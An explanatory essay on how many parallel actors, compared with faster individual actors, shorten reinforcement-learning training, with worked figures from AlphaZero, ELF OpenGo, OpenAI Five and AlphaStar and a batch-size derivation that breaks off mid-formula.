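# Parallel actors in AI training: AlphaZero, OpenAI Five, language models and whether the speed of one instance matters

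## Why training time depends on more than the amount of experience

Reinforcement learning is a method of training AI systems by trial and error. The system attempts a task, a scoring rule marks the attempt, and a training program adjusts the system so that whatever scored well becomes more likely next time. The method works for board games, video games, robot control and, more recently, language models, but it usually needs far more practice than a person does. OpenAI (2019) reported that OpenAI Five, its program for the team video game Dota 2, went through about 45,000 years of play in ten months on the way to beating the world champions. For language models, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, measured practice by the time people would need for the same tasks. On that measure DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, had about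 six years of it. They expected that reinforcement learning on the scale of the largest training runs of the day would call for something like 10,000. (Their company, Mechanize, sells training environments, so a large number suits it.)

A system that needs thousands of years of experience can get it in a practical amount of time in two ways. Each copy of the system can run faster than real time, fitting a year of practice into a day or an hour, or many copies can run at once and pool their experience, in which case no single copy has to be fast. OpenAI Five relied so heavily on pooling that its games ran at about half their normal speed. Pooling can only shorten training so far, though, because some of the learning has to happen in order.

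### The learning loop

OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an introductory course, describes reinforcement learning as a loop between an agent and an environment. The environment is whatever the agent acts on, such as a game, a simulated robot or a computer with a faulty program on it. At each step the agent receives an observation and picks an action. The environment changes in response, and may also change on its own. A number called the reward measures how well things are going, and training aims to maximize the total reward. An *episode* is one complete attempt at a task, such as a match or a maths problem.

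The *policy* is the rule that turns observations into actions. In current systems it is a neural network whose behaviour depends on its *parameters*, a long list of numbers that training can change. An *update* changes the parameters slightly so that actions that led to more reward than usual become more probable. The updated policy then produces somewhat different episodes, which are used for the next update. A run of 1,000 updates must therefore happen in sequence, even with extra hardware, because update 600 starts from the parameters that update 599 produced.

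A single episode does not reliably show how the parameters should change, because a player can make a bad move and still win. The training program therefore averages over many examples, called a *batch*, before each update, which cancels out much of the luck. Batch sizes from different papers are not always directly comparable, because some researchers count complete episodes or responses and others count single positions, time steps or *tokens* (the word fragments that language models read and write). A batch of a million time steps may contain less experience than a batch of a thousand complete episodes.

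Playing and learning can happen on different machines. *IMPALA* (Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues, 2018) describes a training system built this way. Its *actors* are copies of the policy, each running in its own environment. An actor fetches the latest parameters, plays for a fixed number of steps and sends a record of them, called a *rollout*, through a queue to the *learner*. The learner combines rollouts from many actors into one batch and computes the update. When an actor next fetches parameters, it gets a policy trained on the other actors' experience as well as its own.

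In its largest configuration, this system used 500 processors to process 250,000 video frames a second, or about 500 frames a second for each processor. The 250,000 figure is its *throughput*, the experience that all actors together produce per unit of time. *Instance speed* is how fast one actor gets through one episode. A thousand slow actors can match the throughput of ten actors that are each a hundred times faster, but a slow actor still takes a hundred times as long to finish a given episode.

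### Updates multiplied by time per update

The time a run takes by an ordinary clock follows from the chain of updates:

*wall-clock time = number of sequential updates × time per update*

The total amount of experience does not appear in this formula. It equals the number of updates multiplied by the batch size, so the same total can come from many updates with small batches or fewer updates with large ones. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) varied the number of parallel environments in a maze task while holding the total number of steps fixed. More environments meant larger batches and fewer updates, and results generally improved. *FlashNav* (2026), a study of fast training for robot navigation, lists the update schedule, the simulation workload and the experience needed as the factors that determine training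 time.

Adding actors makes each batch larger and each update more reliable, which can reduce the number of updates needed. Making the actors faster instead shortens the time per update, if the learner would otherwise be waiting for episodes to finish.

Take a made-up task whose episodes last ten minutes, and suppose that training needs 1,000 updates, each computed from a batch of 1,000 episodes. That is a million episodes, or 19 years of practice. A single actor has to play them one after another and needs the full 19 years. With 1,000 actors, each plays one episode per update, they all finish after ten minutes, and the run takes 10,000 minutes, or about seven days. (Assume for now that the learner's own computation takes no time.)

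| Arrangement | Updates | Time per update | Wall-clock time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 actor | 1,000 | 6.9 days | 19 years |
| 1,000 actors | 1,000 | 10 minutes | 6.9 days |
| 1,000 actors, each twice as fast | 1,000 | 5 minutes | 3.5 days |
| 2,000 actors, batches of 2,000 episodes | 500 to 1,000 | 10 minutes | 3.5 to 6.9 days |
| 2,000 actors in two alternating groups, batches of 1,000 episodes | 1,000 or more | 5 minutes | 3.5 days or more |

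Doubling the instance speed halves the length of the run. Doubling the number of actors raises throughput by just as much, but may shorten the run by less or not at all. If the batch stays at 1,000 episodes and all actors start together, the additional thousand actors add nothing and the run still takes a week. If their episodes go into the batch, the time saved depends on how noisy the old batch was. If it was mostly noise, an update based on 2,000 episodes may achieve as much as two of the old ones, so 500 updates are enough. If the average over 1,000 episodes was already accurate, the second thousand adds little information, so the run needs nearly as many updates as before and the computing bill roughly doubles.

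Both cases occur in practice. According to OpenAI's *How AI training scales* (2018), doubling a very small batch halves the training time without using more compute, while at very large batch sizes more parallelism doesn't make training any faster. The critical batch size marks the transition between the two. It can't be calculated from the toy case because it depends on the task and on how far training has progressed.

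Training time can also depend on how the engineers arrange the actors. *Staggered Environment Resets Improve Massively Parallel On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measured how long simulated robots took to reach a 70% success rate. When all environments restarted at the same moment, the batch contained many nearly identical samples from the same stage of the task, and the gains from adding environments faded. With staggered restarts, training time kept falling as the number of environments grew, even beyond 6,000.

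The extra actors can also be used as in the last row of the table, where two groups of 1,000 start five minutes apart. A full batch then arrives every five minutes, although each episode still takes ten. By the time a group finishes, the learner has made one update since that group began to play, so every batch comes from a slightly outdated policy. The *staleness* of an experience is the number of updates between the version of the policy that produced it and the version that learns from it. If one update of staleness does no harm, the 2,000 slow actors do as well as 1,000 fast ones, but if it makes learning less efficient, the run needs more than 1,000 updates.

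### When the learner waits

Real episodes vary in length. In *synchronous* training, the learner waits for every rollout to finish before it makes an update, so the slowest rollout determines how long it waits. *WAR* (2026) describes the usual cycle for language models: the model finishes its answers or tasks, a program computes the rewards, and training begins only after both steps are complete, so machines that finish early sit idle. In the toy case, where episodes last ten minutes, a single half-hour episode in every batch would lengthen the run from one week to three.

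Espeholt and colleagues measured how much such waiting can slow a system down. In one test task, episodes varied in length and restarts were slow. Using 48 processors each, a system that synchronised its actors after every step processed 5,000 frames a second, and IMPALA processed 20,500. On a more regular task the gap was narrower, with 9,000 frames a second for the synchronised system and 17,000 for IMPALA.

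IMPALA uses *asynchronous* training, in which acting and learning happen at the same time. *MOLT* (2026), a training framework for language-model agents, applies the idea to episodes that may last seconds or minutes. The learner builds batches from completed groups of rollouts while others continue, so a slow tool or environment delays only its own group. This again causes staleness, which the framework limits by capping how much finished work can queue up.

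The learner may still have to wait when generation and training overlap. *Replay, Don't Resample* (2026) reports a system that generates the answers for the next update while the current one is in progress. Each cycle lasts as long as the slower activity, which was almost always generating answers. The wait was within a few seconds of the longest answer's length divided by the model's writing speed. An answer of 16,000 tokens took 157 seconds at 102 tokens a second and 446 seconds at 36. In this system, instance speed directly determines the time per update, and adding more answers to the batch would not shorten the wait.

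Faster actors can't reduce training time below the time the learner needs to compute its updates. Suppose that each update in the toy case takes two minutes, and that acting and learning alternate. A cycle then lasts twelve minutes, ten of them spent acting. Doubling the instance speed shortens the cycle to seven minutes, a saving of about 40% instead of the 50% expected from the simple arithmetic.

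### The environment's clock, the model's thinking speed and the rate of updates

"Faster than real time" can refer to any of three speeds, and a training run can be fast in one and slow in another.

The environment's clock sets how quickly events unfold in the game or simulation. Engineers can run a simulator's clock quickly, slowly or in bursts, but they can't choose the speed of a physical environment.

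The model's thinking speed is the rate at which it computes its actions, usually measured in tokens per second for a language model. The effect of this speed depends on whether the environment pauses while the model thinks. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (Schneider, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) calls an environment synchronous if it pauses until the agent acts (a different sense of the word from synchronous training) and real-time if it keeps running. Most coding and mathematics environments pause. In such an environment, slow thinking only makes the episode longer. If a ten-minute episode consists of eight minutes of thinking and two of running the environment, a model that thinks twice as fast finishes in six minutes with exactly the same experience.

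In a real-time environment, slow thinking changes what happens. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models on 50 web and game tasks under different clocks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 completed 70% of the tasks when the environment paused during its reasoning and 14% when the environment kept running. When the environment instead advanced one second for every 64 tokens, whatever the hardware, the model completed 30%. Faster chips would therefore not have closed the whole gap, because the model also used more tokens than the situations allowed. Experiments by Schneider and colleagues show that time pressure matters for training too. An agent that had practised only in versions of the games Frogger and Snake that paused for it lost at least 97% of its reward under the heaviest time pressure. More actors playing the paused versions would have added experience, but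 no practice at acting under time pressure.

Finally, the rate of updates is how often the learner changes the parameters. It can be far higher than the rate at which any actor finishes an episode. A Dota 2 match lasts about 45 minutes of game time, but the actors ran the game at half speed, so each match took them about an hour and a half. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) reports that the learner took in a new batch roughly every two seconds, or about 2,700 batches per match. This was possible because the actors sent pieces of games that were still in progress. When the reward arrives only at the end of an episode, early pieces carry much less information about which actions were good.

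### What makes a run too slow to finish

*An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018) explains that how far training can run in parallel affects what AI developers can build. A training run that cannot spread across enough devices may take too long to be practical, however much computing power the developer owns.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that training a leading language model for more than about nine months is not worthwhile, because chips and algorithms improve so quickly that the developer would do better to start later with better ones. The estimate is rough, with a 90% range of 6 to 14 months. Nine months is about 6,600 hours, so if every update has to wait for a fresh one-hour episode, the run has time for about 6,600 updates. If each episode lasts a day, it has time for about 270.

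If each episode of the toy task lasts a day, its 1,000 updates take 2.7 years. A million actors would not bring that under nine months unless the larger batches cut the number of updates by almost three quarters, or the learner could use unfinished or stale episodes. Actors four times as fast would bring it under nine months without either change, if the environment allowed that speed. A public exchange over the essay *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* was partly about how many real tasks are like this. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, expected massive parallelism to keep the sequential part of training short, while one of the essay's authors expected real-world interaction to remain a substantial bottleneck, even with 10,000 copies running at once.

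## AlphaZero: thousands of processors playing at once

AlphaZero, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself, starting from random play. One of its chess games took less than four seconds, far shorter than the day-long episodes of some other training tasks. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reported that AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the champion chess program of 2016, after four hours of training. It played about 20 million games in that time, which was possible because 5,000 processors played at once and each played much faster than a person does.

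### From a game to an update

AlphaZero has a single neural network, which takes a board position *s* and outputs *p*, a probability for each possible move, and *v*, an estimate of the result between −1 (a loss) and +1 (a win). To choose a move in training, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search of 800 simulations. Each simulation tries out a continuation from the current position, favouring moves that have a high probability from the network, a good average value so far and few earlier visits. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program adds that value to the averages of the moves that led there. After the last simulation, the moves' shares of the visits give a second set of probabilities, *π*. The program picks its move from these, then does the same for the other side.

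Search makes the network a much stronger player. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, reports that AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, had a rating of 5,185 Elo points with search and 3,055 without it. (A lead of 200 points corresponds to winning about 75% of games.) The search probabilities can therefore serve as a training target for the network.

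When a game ends, the rules give the result *z*: −1, 0 or +1. The program stores every position of the game together with its *π* and with *z*. A game of 92 moves thus yields 92 examples, each with its own target for the next move, which is a good deal more information than the result alone. The learner draws a batch of stored positions and changes the network's parameters *θ* to reduce the loss:

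*l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²*

The first term is the squared error of the predicted result. The second, a sum over the moves *a*, is smallest when the network's probabilities equal those of the search. If the search gave 600 of its 800 visits to one move and 200 to another, while the network gave each a probability of 50%, the term is 0.69. It falls to 0.56 as the network's probabilities approach 75% and 25%. The last term penalises large parameters so that the network does not simply memorise its examples, and the constant *c* sets the size of the penalty. The improved network guides the next searches, which produce better targets.

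### Dropping the 55% test

AlphaGo Zero used the same kind of loss but tested new networks before using them for self-play. Every 1,000 updates, a candidate network played 400 games against the best player so far and replaced it only if it won more than 55% of them. The best player then generated 25,000 self-play games in each iteration. The test kept weak networks from generating the training data, and the margin reduced the chance that a network would be promoted by luck. AlphaZero drops the test, updates a single network continually and always generates games with the latest parameters.

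Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *ELF OpenGo*, compared AlphaGo Zero's training procedure with AlphaZero's while rebuilding AlphaZero for Go at Facebook. They trained a small network for 12 hours with each procedure, and the one trained with AlphaZero's won all 100 games against the other. They had expected a large gap because AlphaGo Zero's procedure involves a lot of waiting. In their version of it, every actor abandoned its current game whenever a new player took over, and removing these stops raised the output of games more than fivefold. The original AlphaGo Zero may have lost less to such stops, since its playing, learning and testing already ran in parallel.

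### Nine hours of chess

For the full runs, DeepMind used 5,000 first-generation TPUs (tensor processing units, Google's chips for neural networks) to generate games and 64 second-generation TPUs to train the network. Each run made 700,000 updates with batches of 4,096 positions. The first three rows of the table come from the Methods section of the 2017 paper, and the others are calculations that assume each TPU played one game at a time.

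| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training time | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours |
| Games | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million |
| Thinking time per move | 40 ms | 80 ms | 200 ms |
| Games per second, all TPUs | 1,360 | 560 | 170 |
| Time per game on one TPU | 3.7 s | 9 s | 29 s |
| Implied moves per game | 92 | 113 | 146 |

The assumption of one game per TPU holds up well. Ninety-two moves, or 46 for each side, is a plausible length for a chess game. In its matches, AlphaZero searched 80,000 chess positions a second on four TPUs, or 20,000 on each. At that rate, one TPU runs 800 simulations in exactly 40 milliseconds.

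The learner made about 22 updates a second, or some 80 during a single chess game, so by the end of a game the opening moves came from a network at least 80 updates old. Much of the training data was probably far older. AlphaGo Zero's learner drew its positions from the latest 500,000 games, and if AlphaZero's did the same, the oldest of them were six minutes, or 8,000 updates, old. This did little harm, probably because the training targets age slowly. If a search has found a good move in some position, the move is still good after the network has changed.

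In 2018 *Science* published a revised account, Silver, Hubert and colleagues' *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*. It gives the same chess figures, including the 300,000 updates before AlphaZero passed Stockfish, but lists 16 training TPUs instead of 64 and a Go run of 13 days instead of 34 hours.

Both Go runs eventually passed AlphaGo Lee, the program that beat Lee Sedol in 2016. The earlier run did so after 165,000 updates at 0.17 seconds each, or 8 hours. The later one needed only 74,000 updates, but at 1.5 seconds each they took 30 hours. 5,000 actors can play many more games in 1.5 seconds than in 0.17, and this extra experience seems to have replaced some of the updates. But the later version also let the learning-rate schedule, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, differ between types of game, so the comparison can't show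 whether the extra experience was the cause.

### Parallel play and fast play

Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game-playing programs, concludes that computers learn these games faster than people, who need years of dedicated study. That is true in calendar time but not in the number of games played. Tian and colleagues point out that their program needed orders of magnitude more games than a professional player.

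To see where the calendar advantage comes from, assume a human-paced game allows one minute per move, the time limit in AlphaZero's first matches against Stockfish. A game of 92 moves then lasts 92 minutes.

| How the 44 million chess games are played | Time needed |
|---|---|
| One at a time, one minute per move | 7,700 years |
| One at a time, 40 ms per move | 5.1 years |
| 5,000 at a time, one minute per move | 1.5 years |
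| 5,000 at a time, 40 ms per move | 9 hours |

Fast play accounts for a factor of 1,500 and parallel play for a factor of 5,000, which multiply to 7.5 million. The first factor depends on the pace assumed for the human, and would be only 125 against a player who spends five seconds on each move. At any reasonable human pace, AlphaZero was both much faster than a human and highly parallel, so it is not a pure case of parallelism replacing speed. OpenAI Five's games, by contrast, ran at half speed.

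If each move had taken a minute, 7.5 million actors could in theory still have produced 44 million games in about nine hours, but each would have finished only five games, and the first results would have arrived a sixth of the way through. AlphaZero's TPUs each played about 8,800 chess games in succession, so the later games came from a network that had learned from thousands of earlier rounds. Five rounds seem very few for a program that begins with random moves, but AlphaZero's record doesn't indicate how many between five and 8,800 it needed.

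### Hour-long games in ELF OpenGo

ELF OpenGo narrows the gap, at least for Go. Tian and colleagues used 2,000 graphics processors (GPUs) for self-play and another eight for training. The program became superhuman after nine days. The complete run took about 16 days and comprised 20 million games and 1.5 million updates, each from a batch of 2,048 positions. (The evidence for "superhuman" is partly indirect. An earlier prototype had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals, and the new network caught up with that prototype after about a million updates.)

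A GPU works most efficiently when it evaluates many positions together, so each GPU ran 32 self-play workers. If each worker played one game at a time, 64,000 games were in progress at once. Each GPU made roughly one move a second across all its games, so each game advanced by one move about every 32 seconds. Dividing 64,000 by the overall rate of 14.5 finished games a second gives 74 minutes per game, in line with the developers' figure of about an hour.

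AlphaZero is much closer to a pure case of parallelism. Compared with one player taking a minute per move, it gained a factor of about two from faster play and a factor of 64,000 from parallel play. Each game took 74 minutes, so each worker played about 175 games in the nine days. About 175 rounds of slow games, one after another, were therefore enough to go from random moves to superhuman Go. Fewer might have been enough, since nobody tried to minimize the number.

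The learner released a new version of the network every 10 to 15 minutes, well before a game could finish, and the workers switched to it mid-game. As a result, a single game might include moves from five or more versions. The developers checked whether this mattered and found only a mild effect. The learner's store of recent games already mixed the output of more than 25 versions.

### Nobody varied the actors alone

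Comparing these runs doesn't isolate the effect of adding actors, because other things changed too. AlphaGo Zero took 36 hours to pass AlphaGo Lee, and AlphaZero took eight, according to the 2017 paper. But AlphaZero also dropped the 55% test, halved the number of simulations per move and doubled the batch size. The AlphaGo Zero paper doesn't give the number of actors. Its 4.9 million games in three days, at 0.4 seconds a move, suggest about 1,500 games at once if a game lasted 200 moves. ELF OpenGo used different chips from both, and its batch size and search settings also differed from AlphaZero's.

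No one has reported training AlphaZero with 2,500 or 10,000 TPUs and everything else unchanged. With half the actors, training for chess might have taken 18 hours, or only slightly more than nine. Silver and colleagues found that independent runs reached similar strength, so the result was probably not luck, but this doesn't show how many actors it required.

In chess, AlphaZero may have had more actors than it needed. They produced about 63 games, or 5,800 new positions, for every update, but the learner drew only 4,096 positions, so it could not use every one even once. ELF OpenGo had no actors to spare. They produced about 13 games per update, and training suffered when the ratio fell well below ten, probably because the network began to overfit to the games it had. The developers therefore saw little use in adding machines to the learner, which would have used up games faster than the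 actors could replace them.

### An exact simulator and an automatic score

All this experience was easy to generate partly because a computer can simulate a board game exactly. ELF OpenGo's game engine took 1.2 microseconds to carry out a move, while a GPU took about a second to choose one, so nearly all the time went into choosing moves. The search also depends on exact simulation, because it plays out hundreds of continuations from each position and must return to the same starting point every time.

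The second condition is an automatic score. AlphaZero's training program got the result immediately by applying the rules to the final position. It counted chess and shogi games that went on too long as draws, and it scored Go under a version of the rules that gives a definite result even when the players stop before settling every boundary. With both conditions met, adding an actor required another chip but no opponent, referee or physical equipment. Sceptics argue that most real tasks lack this advantage.

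## OpenAI Five: games run at half speed

A computer can score Dota 2 automatically, as it can chess, but takes much longer to simulate it. OpenAI (2018) reported that the game's logic takes milliseconds per frame to run, compared with nanoseconds for a chess engine. Two teams of five players try to destroy the main building in each other's base, and each player controls a character called a hero. Each team sees only the parts of the map near its own units. OpenAI Five started from random play and learned by playing against itself, without imitating human games or using the kind of search AlphaZero used.

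Berner and colleagues ran the games at about half speed because the same machines could then run slightly more than twice as many. For example, machines that can run 1,000 games at normal speed produce 1,000 hours of play per hour. If they can run 2,100 games at half speed, they produce 1,050. (These numbers are invented because the developers didn't publish theirs.) Each game took twice as long, but total throughput was probably a few per cent higher.

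The paper doesn't explain why halving the speed allowed more than twice as many games to run in parallel, but waiting is a likely reason. A game can't continue until the policy, which runs on a different machine, has chosen the heroes' next actions. A machine with more games can work on some while others wait.

Running the games at half speed didn't change what the policy observed, because the game paused whenever an action was late. The policy reacted to an event five to eight frames later, an average of 217 milliseconds of game time, however long those frames took to compute.

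### The path of the data

The training system consisted mainly of three large pools of machines. Rollout machines ran the game on ordinary processors. At every fourth frame, which counts as one time step, they sent their observations to a pool of GPUs, which ran the policy to choose the actions. The policy was a neural network with 159 million parameters, and the GPUs ran it on about 60 observations at a time. Each actor was therefore split between a processor that ran its game and a GPU that it shared with many other actors. The latest policy played itself in 80% of games and played older versions in the rest, so that it would not lose the ability to beat them.

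After 256 time steps, a rollout machine sent the recorded segment to the third pool, the optimiser GPUs, which together formed the learner. Each optimiser GPU kept a store of 4,096 samples, each 16 time steps long. For every update it drew 120 of them at random and calculated how the parameters should change. The system averaged these results across all the optimiser GPUs and applied the same change to every copy of the network. At the peak there were 1,536 optimiser GPUs, so the batch size was:

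*120 samples × 16 time steps × 1,536 GPUs = 2,949,120 time steps*

This is 109 hours of play, or about 147 complete games of 45 minutes. But the batch consisted of 184,320 two-second snippets drawn at random from a very large number of games, so it had far more variety than 147 complete games would have had.

After every 32 updates, the optimisers published the new parameters to a central store. The GPUs that chose actions checked the store frequently and switched to the new version mid-game. The table shows how the units relate, assuming one update every two seconds.

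| Unit | Game time | Clock time at half speed | Updates in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time step (4 frames) | 0.13 s | 0.27 s | 0.13 |
| Sample (16 time steps) | 2.1 s | 4.3 s | 2 |
| Segment (16 samples) | 34 s | 68 s | 34 |
| Game (about 80 segments) | 45 min | 90 min | 2,700 |

A segment took about as long to play as the learner took to produce a new version. The developers designed the system this way to keep staleness below about one version, or 32 updates, after older data slowed learning considerably in tests.

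### Learning from unfinished games

If the learner had waited for complete games played with the latest parameters, each update would have had to wait for the longest games, which took up to two hours. At two hours per update, 180 days of training allows 2,160 updates, and seven million would take 1,600 years. OpenAI Five made about seven million updates, since the developers' log shows version 220,076 on 5 April 2019 and each version stands for 32 updates. Two hours of play from all the actors would have made an enormous batch, so fewer updates could have been enough. But in OpenAI's own tests, larger batches reduced the number of updates needed less than proportionally, and a reduction of more than 99.9% is hard to imagine.

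In the first version of the system, actors sent in complete games, and the learner avoided the wait by continuing to train on older data. By the time a game arrived, its opening could be several hours and thousands of updates old, and Berner and colleagues found that updates computed from such data were "often useless or destructive". Sending shorter segments solved this problem but required a way to judge actions long before the game ended.

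Part of the solution was a reward for intermediate achievements. The policy earned reward for collecting resources, for example, as well as for winning. The rest came from a second output of the network, *V(s)*, which predicts the total future reward from a situation *s*. The learner compares successive predictions:

*δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)*

Here *rₜ* is the reward at time step *t*, and *γ* is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The result, *δₜ*, is positive if the step turned out better than predicted and negative if it turned out worse. If an ambush kills three heroes, the prediction drops within seconds, even though the match may continue for another half hour. To judge an action, the learner adds up the surprises that follow it, with decreasing weights:

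*Aₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …*

An action with a positive *A* becomes more probable. OpenAI Five used *λ* = 0.95, so a surprise 20 steps later (2.7 seconds of game time) has about 35% of the weight of an immediate one. After 256 steps the weight is about two millionths. Cutting off the sum at the end of a segment therefore makes little difference, except for actions in the segment's last few seconds.

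Consequences that appear minutes later can still affect learning, because they change the predictions. For example, the network had a separate output that estimated its chance of winning. In the last segment of a game, the target for this estimate was the actual result. In every earlier segment, the target was the network's own estimate at the end of that segment, so information about how games end spread backwards one segment at a time, over many updates. The developers also resumed training a skilled policy with different values of *γ*. The policy played better when rewards further ahead counted for more, up to the longest horizons they tried, which were 6 to 12 minutes, or 10 to 20 times the length of a segment.

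The intermediate rewards sped up learning but weren't necessary. In a small experiment that rewarded only winning, the policy still learned to beat a hand-written program consistently, although it needed far more experience. In an earlier one-against-one version of the game, OpenAI found that training on wins and losses alone was about ten times slower and reached a lower level of skill.

Learning from segments also explains why half speed did so little harm. If every update had waited for complete games, halving the speed would have doubled the time per update. With segments, the only delay was that each one took 68 seconds to play instead of 34. The developers could probably have avoided this delay by halving the segments to 128 steps, which is still much longer than the 20 or so steps that matter most in the sum. They published no training run at normal speed for comparison, so the evidence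 that half speed was better is their measurement of throughput and the strong results of the run.

### How many games ran at once

OpenAI reported that the system gained an average of 250 years of experience a day. That is about 91,000 days of play, which would require about 91,000 simultaneous games at normal speed. At half speed, it requires twice as many, or about 183,000.

The processor counts support this estimate. Berner and colleagues list between 80,000 and 172,800 processors for running games, which implies one or two games on each. In June 2018 the system produced 180 years of play a day on 128,000 processor cores. If the games already ran at half speed, about 131,000 were running at once, almost exactly one per core.

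The rate at which the learner consumed data provides another check on the number of games. At half speed, each team in a game produces 3.75 time steps a second. The developers give a batch of two million time steps every two seconds as typical, which requires 267,000 teams, or 133,000 games if the learner used the experience of both sides. The peak batch of 2.9 million requires 197,000 games. The estimates need not agree exactly, because the size of the system varied during the run, but they all put the number of games between 130,000 and 200,000.

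Playing games in parallel let OpenAI Five gather experience 183,000 times faster than a single game at that speed would have, but running each game at half normal speed halved the total rate. AlphaZero and ELF OpenGo gained from both parallel play and faster games.

Some of the games still had to be played one after another. Each game took 90 minutes, so a processor that ran one at a time could complete 16 a day, or about 2,900 in 180 days. That is fewer than in AlphaZero's chess run, but many more than ELF OpenGo needed.

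### 180 days of training

The run lasted from 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019. Training took 180 days of those ten months, and restarts and returns to earlier versions took the rest. At 250 years of play a day, 180 days add up to OpenAI's total of about 45,000 years.

OpenAI Five had used 770±50 petaflop/s-days of computing by the time it played the world champions. (One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day.) This figure covers only the optimiser GPUs, which accounted for about 30% of the cost. The GPUs that chose actions and the processors that ran the games each accounted for another 30%, so producing the experience cost about twice as much as learning from it. Everything else made up the remaining 10%.

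In August 2018, after about 10,000 years of play, OpenAI Five lost both its games at The International, Dota's main annual tournament. OpenAI had usually improved its Dota programs by increasing the scale of training, but this run already used most of the project's computing power, so the only remaining option was to train for longer. The final version was trained with eight times as much compute as the August version and beat it in 99.9% of games.

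On 13 April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0 in a best-of-three match. The games lasted 38 and 21 minutes. Over four days later that month, anyone could play against it online. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games against 3,193 teams, and 29 teams beat it at least once. Excluding the 3,140 wins in which the human players abandoned the game, it won 99.0%. All these games used a restricted version of Dota 2, with 17 of the 117 heroes and without a few items. Hand-written rules also handled some decisions, such as the order in which heroes bought equipment.

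The method needed less experience than the 45,000 years used to train OpenAI Five. During training, the developers changed the network and the makers of Dota 2 changed the game. The developers used a procedure they call surgery more than 20 times to transfer the trained network to a new design or a new version of the game. Afterwards they trained a second policy, Rerun, from scratch with the final settings. Training Rerun took two months and 150±5 petaflop/s-days, about a fifth of the original compute, and Rerun won more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five.

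Rerun used 51,200 processors for its games. If each ran one game at half speed, two months of training would amount to about 4,300 years of play, roughly a tenth of the original total. Each processor would have played about 1,000 games, one after another. Rerun benefited from what the developers learned during the first run, so a team starting without that knowledge would probably need more play.

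### From Atari to StarCraft

Parallel actors were already common in research on Atari video games, according to figures compiled by Stooke and Abbeel (2019) in *Doing More with More*. DeepMind's DQN learned from a single copy of a game at 230 frames a second and needed about ten days for 200 million frames. In 2015, DeepMind's Gorila system spread both acting and learning over many machines. A3C followed in 2016 with 16 copies on one computer, each computing its own updates to a shared network. Together they processed 3,500 frames a second, or 219 per copy, so the gain over DQN came entirely from the number of copies, not their speed. Ape-X, a 2018 system, reached 50,000 frames a second on 376 processor cores, or only 133 per core. OpenAI Five kept the division between actors and learner used in IMPALA, also from 2018, but moved the choice of actions to shared GPUs.

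AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, reached a similar scale at about the same time. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) describes a league of 12 agents that trained against one another and against earlier versions for 44 days. Each agent played 16,000 matches at once, for a total of 192,000, close to the estimate for OpenAI Five. Shared TPUs computed the actions for many matches together. The actors fetched new parameters every ten seconds, while a match takes about ten minutes of game time. The final agents ranked above 99.8% of ranked human players. They had a head start because they first learned to imitate people from 971,000 recorded games.

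The best-known figure for AlphaStar's experience is up to 200 years of play per agent, from DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019). It describes an earlier version, which trained for 14 days. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, quotes DeepMind's team explaining that 200 years was the maximum for any agent and corresponds to about ten million games.

Vinyals and colleagues don't give the total game time played in the 44-day league, but their other figures allow an estimate. Each agent's learner processed about 50,000 steps a second, and the agents waited an average of 0.37 seconds of game time between observations. Over 44 days, that comes to 2,200 years per agent. The learner used its recorded experience twice, so the amount of new play may have been only half that. To produce 2,200 years of play, the 16,000 matches would have had to run at 1.2 times normal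 speed, and to produce 1,100 years, at about 0.6 times. AlphaStar's matches therefore probably ran at close to human pace or slower.

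## Theory: how far larger batches can replace sequential updates

OpenAI Five made about seven million sequential updates. Larger batches might have lowered that number. In the toy case of ten-minute episodes, doubling the batch saved between none and half of the updates. McCandlish and colleagues started from the progress a single update can make and derived a formula for where a training run falls between these extremes.

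### The gain from one update

Training lowers a number called the loss, which is high when the model does badly. In reinforcement learning, developers construct the loss from the rewards so that lowering it makes well-rewarded actions more likely. For a model with only one parameter, *θ*, the loss plotted against *θ* is a curve. The slope of the curve at the current value of *θ* is the gradient, *G*, and the rate at which the slope changes is the curvature, *H*.

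The learner can't observe *G* directly. Individual examples give estimates that scatter around *G* with variance *σ²*, and the learner uses *g*, the average of these estimates over a batch. If the batch contains *B* independent examples, *g* has variance *σ²/B*, so a batch four times as large halves the typical error.

An update changes the parameter from *θ* to *θ − εg*, where *ε* is the step size, or learning rate. To second order, the new loss is:

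*L(θ − εg) ≈ L(θ) − εgG + ½ε²Hg²*

The middle term is the improvement the step would make if the slope stayed constant. The last term corrects for curvature. In a valley, the ground flattens and then rises again, so a step that is too long overshoots the bottom.

Different batches give different values of *g*. On average *g* equals *G*, but *g²* averages *G² + σ²/B*, because errors in either direction have positive squares. The expected improvement is therefore:

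*ΔL = εG² − ½ε²H(G² + σ²/B)*

Noise affects only the term that reduces the improvement, and this term grows with the square of the step size. A noisy gradient therefore calls for short steps. Setting the derivative with respect to *ε* to zero gives the best step size, and inserting that step size gives the best improvement:

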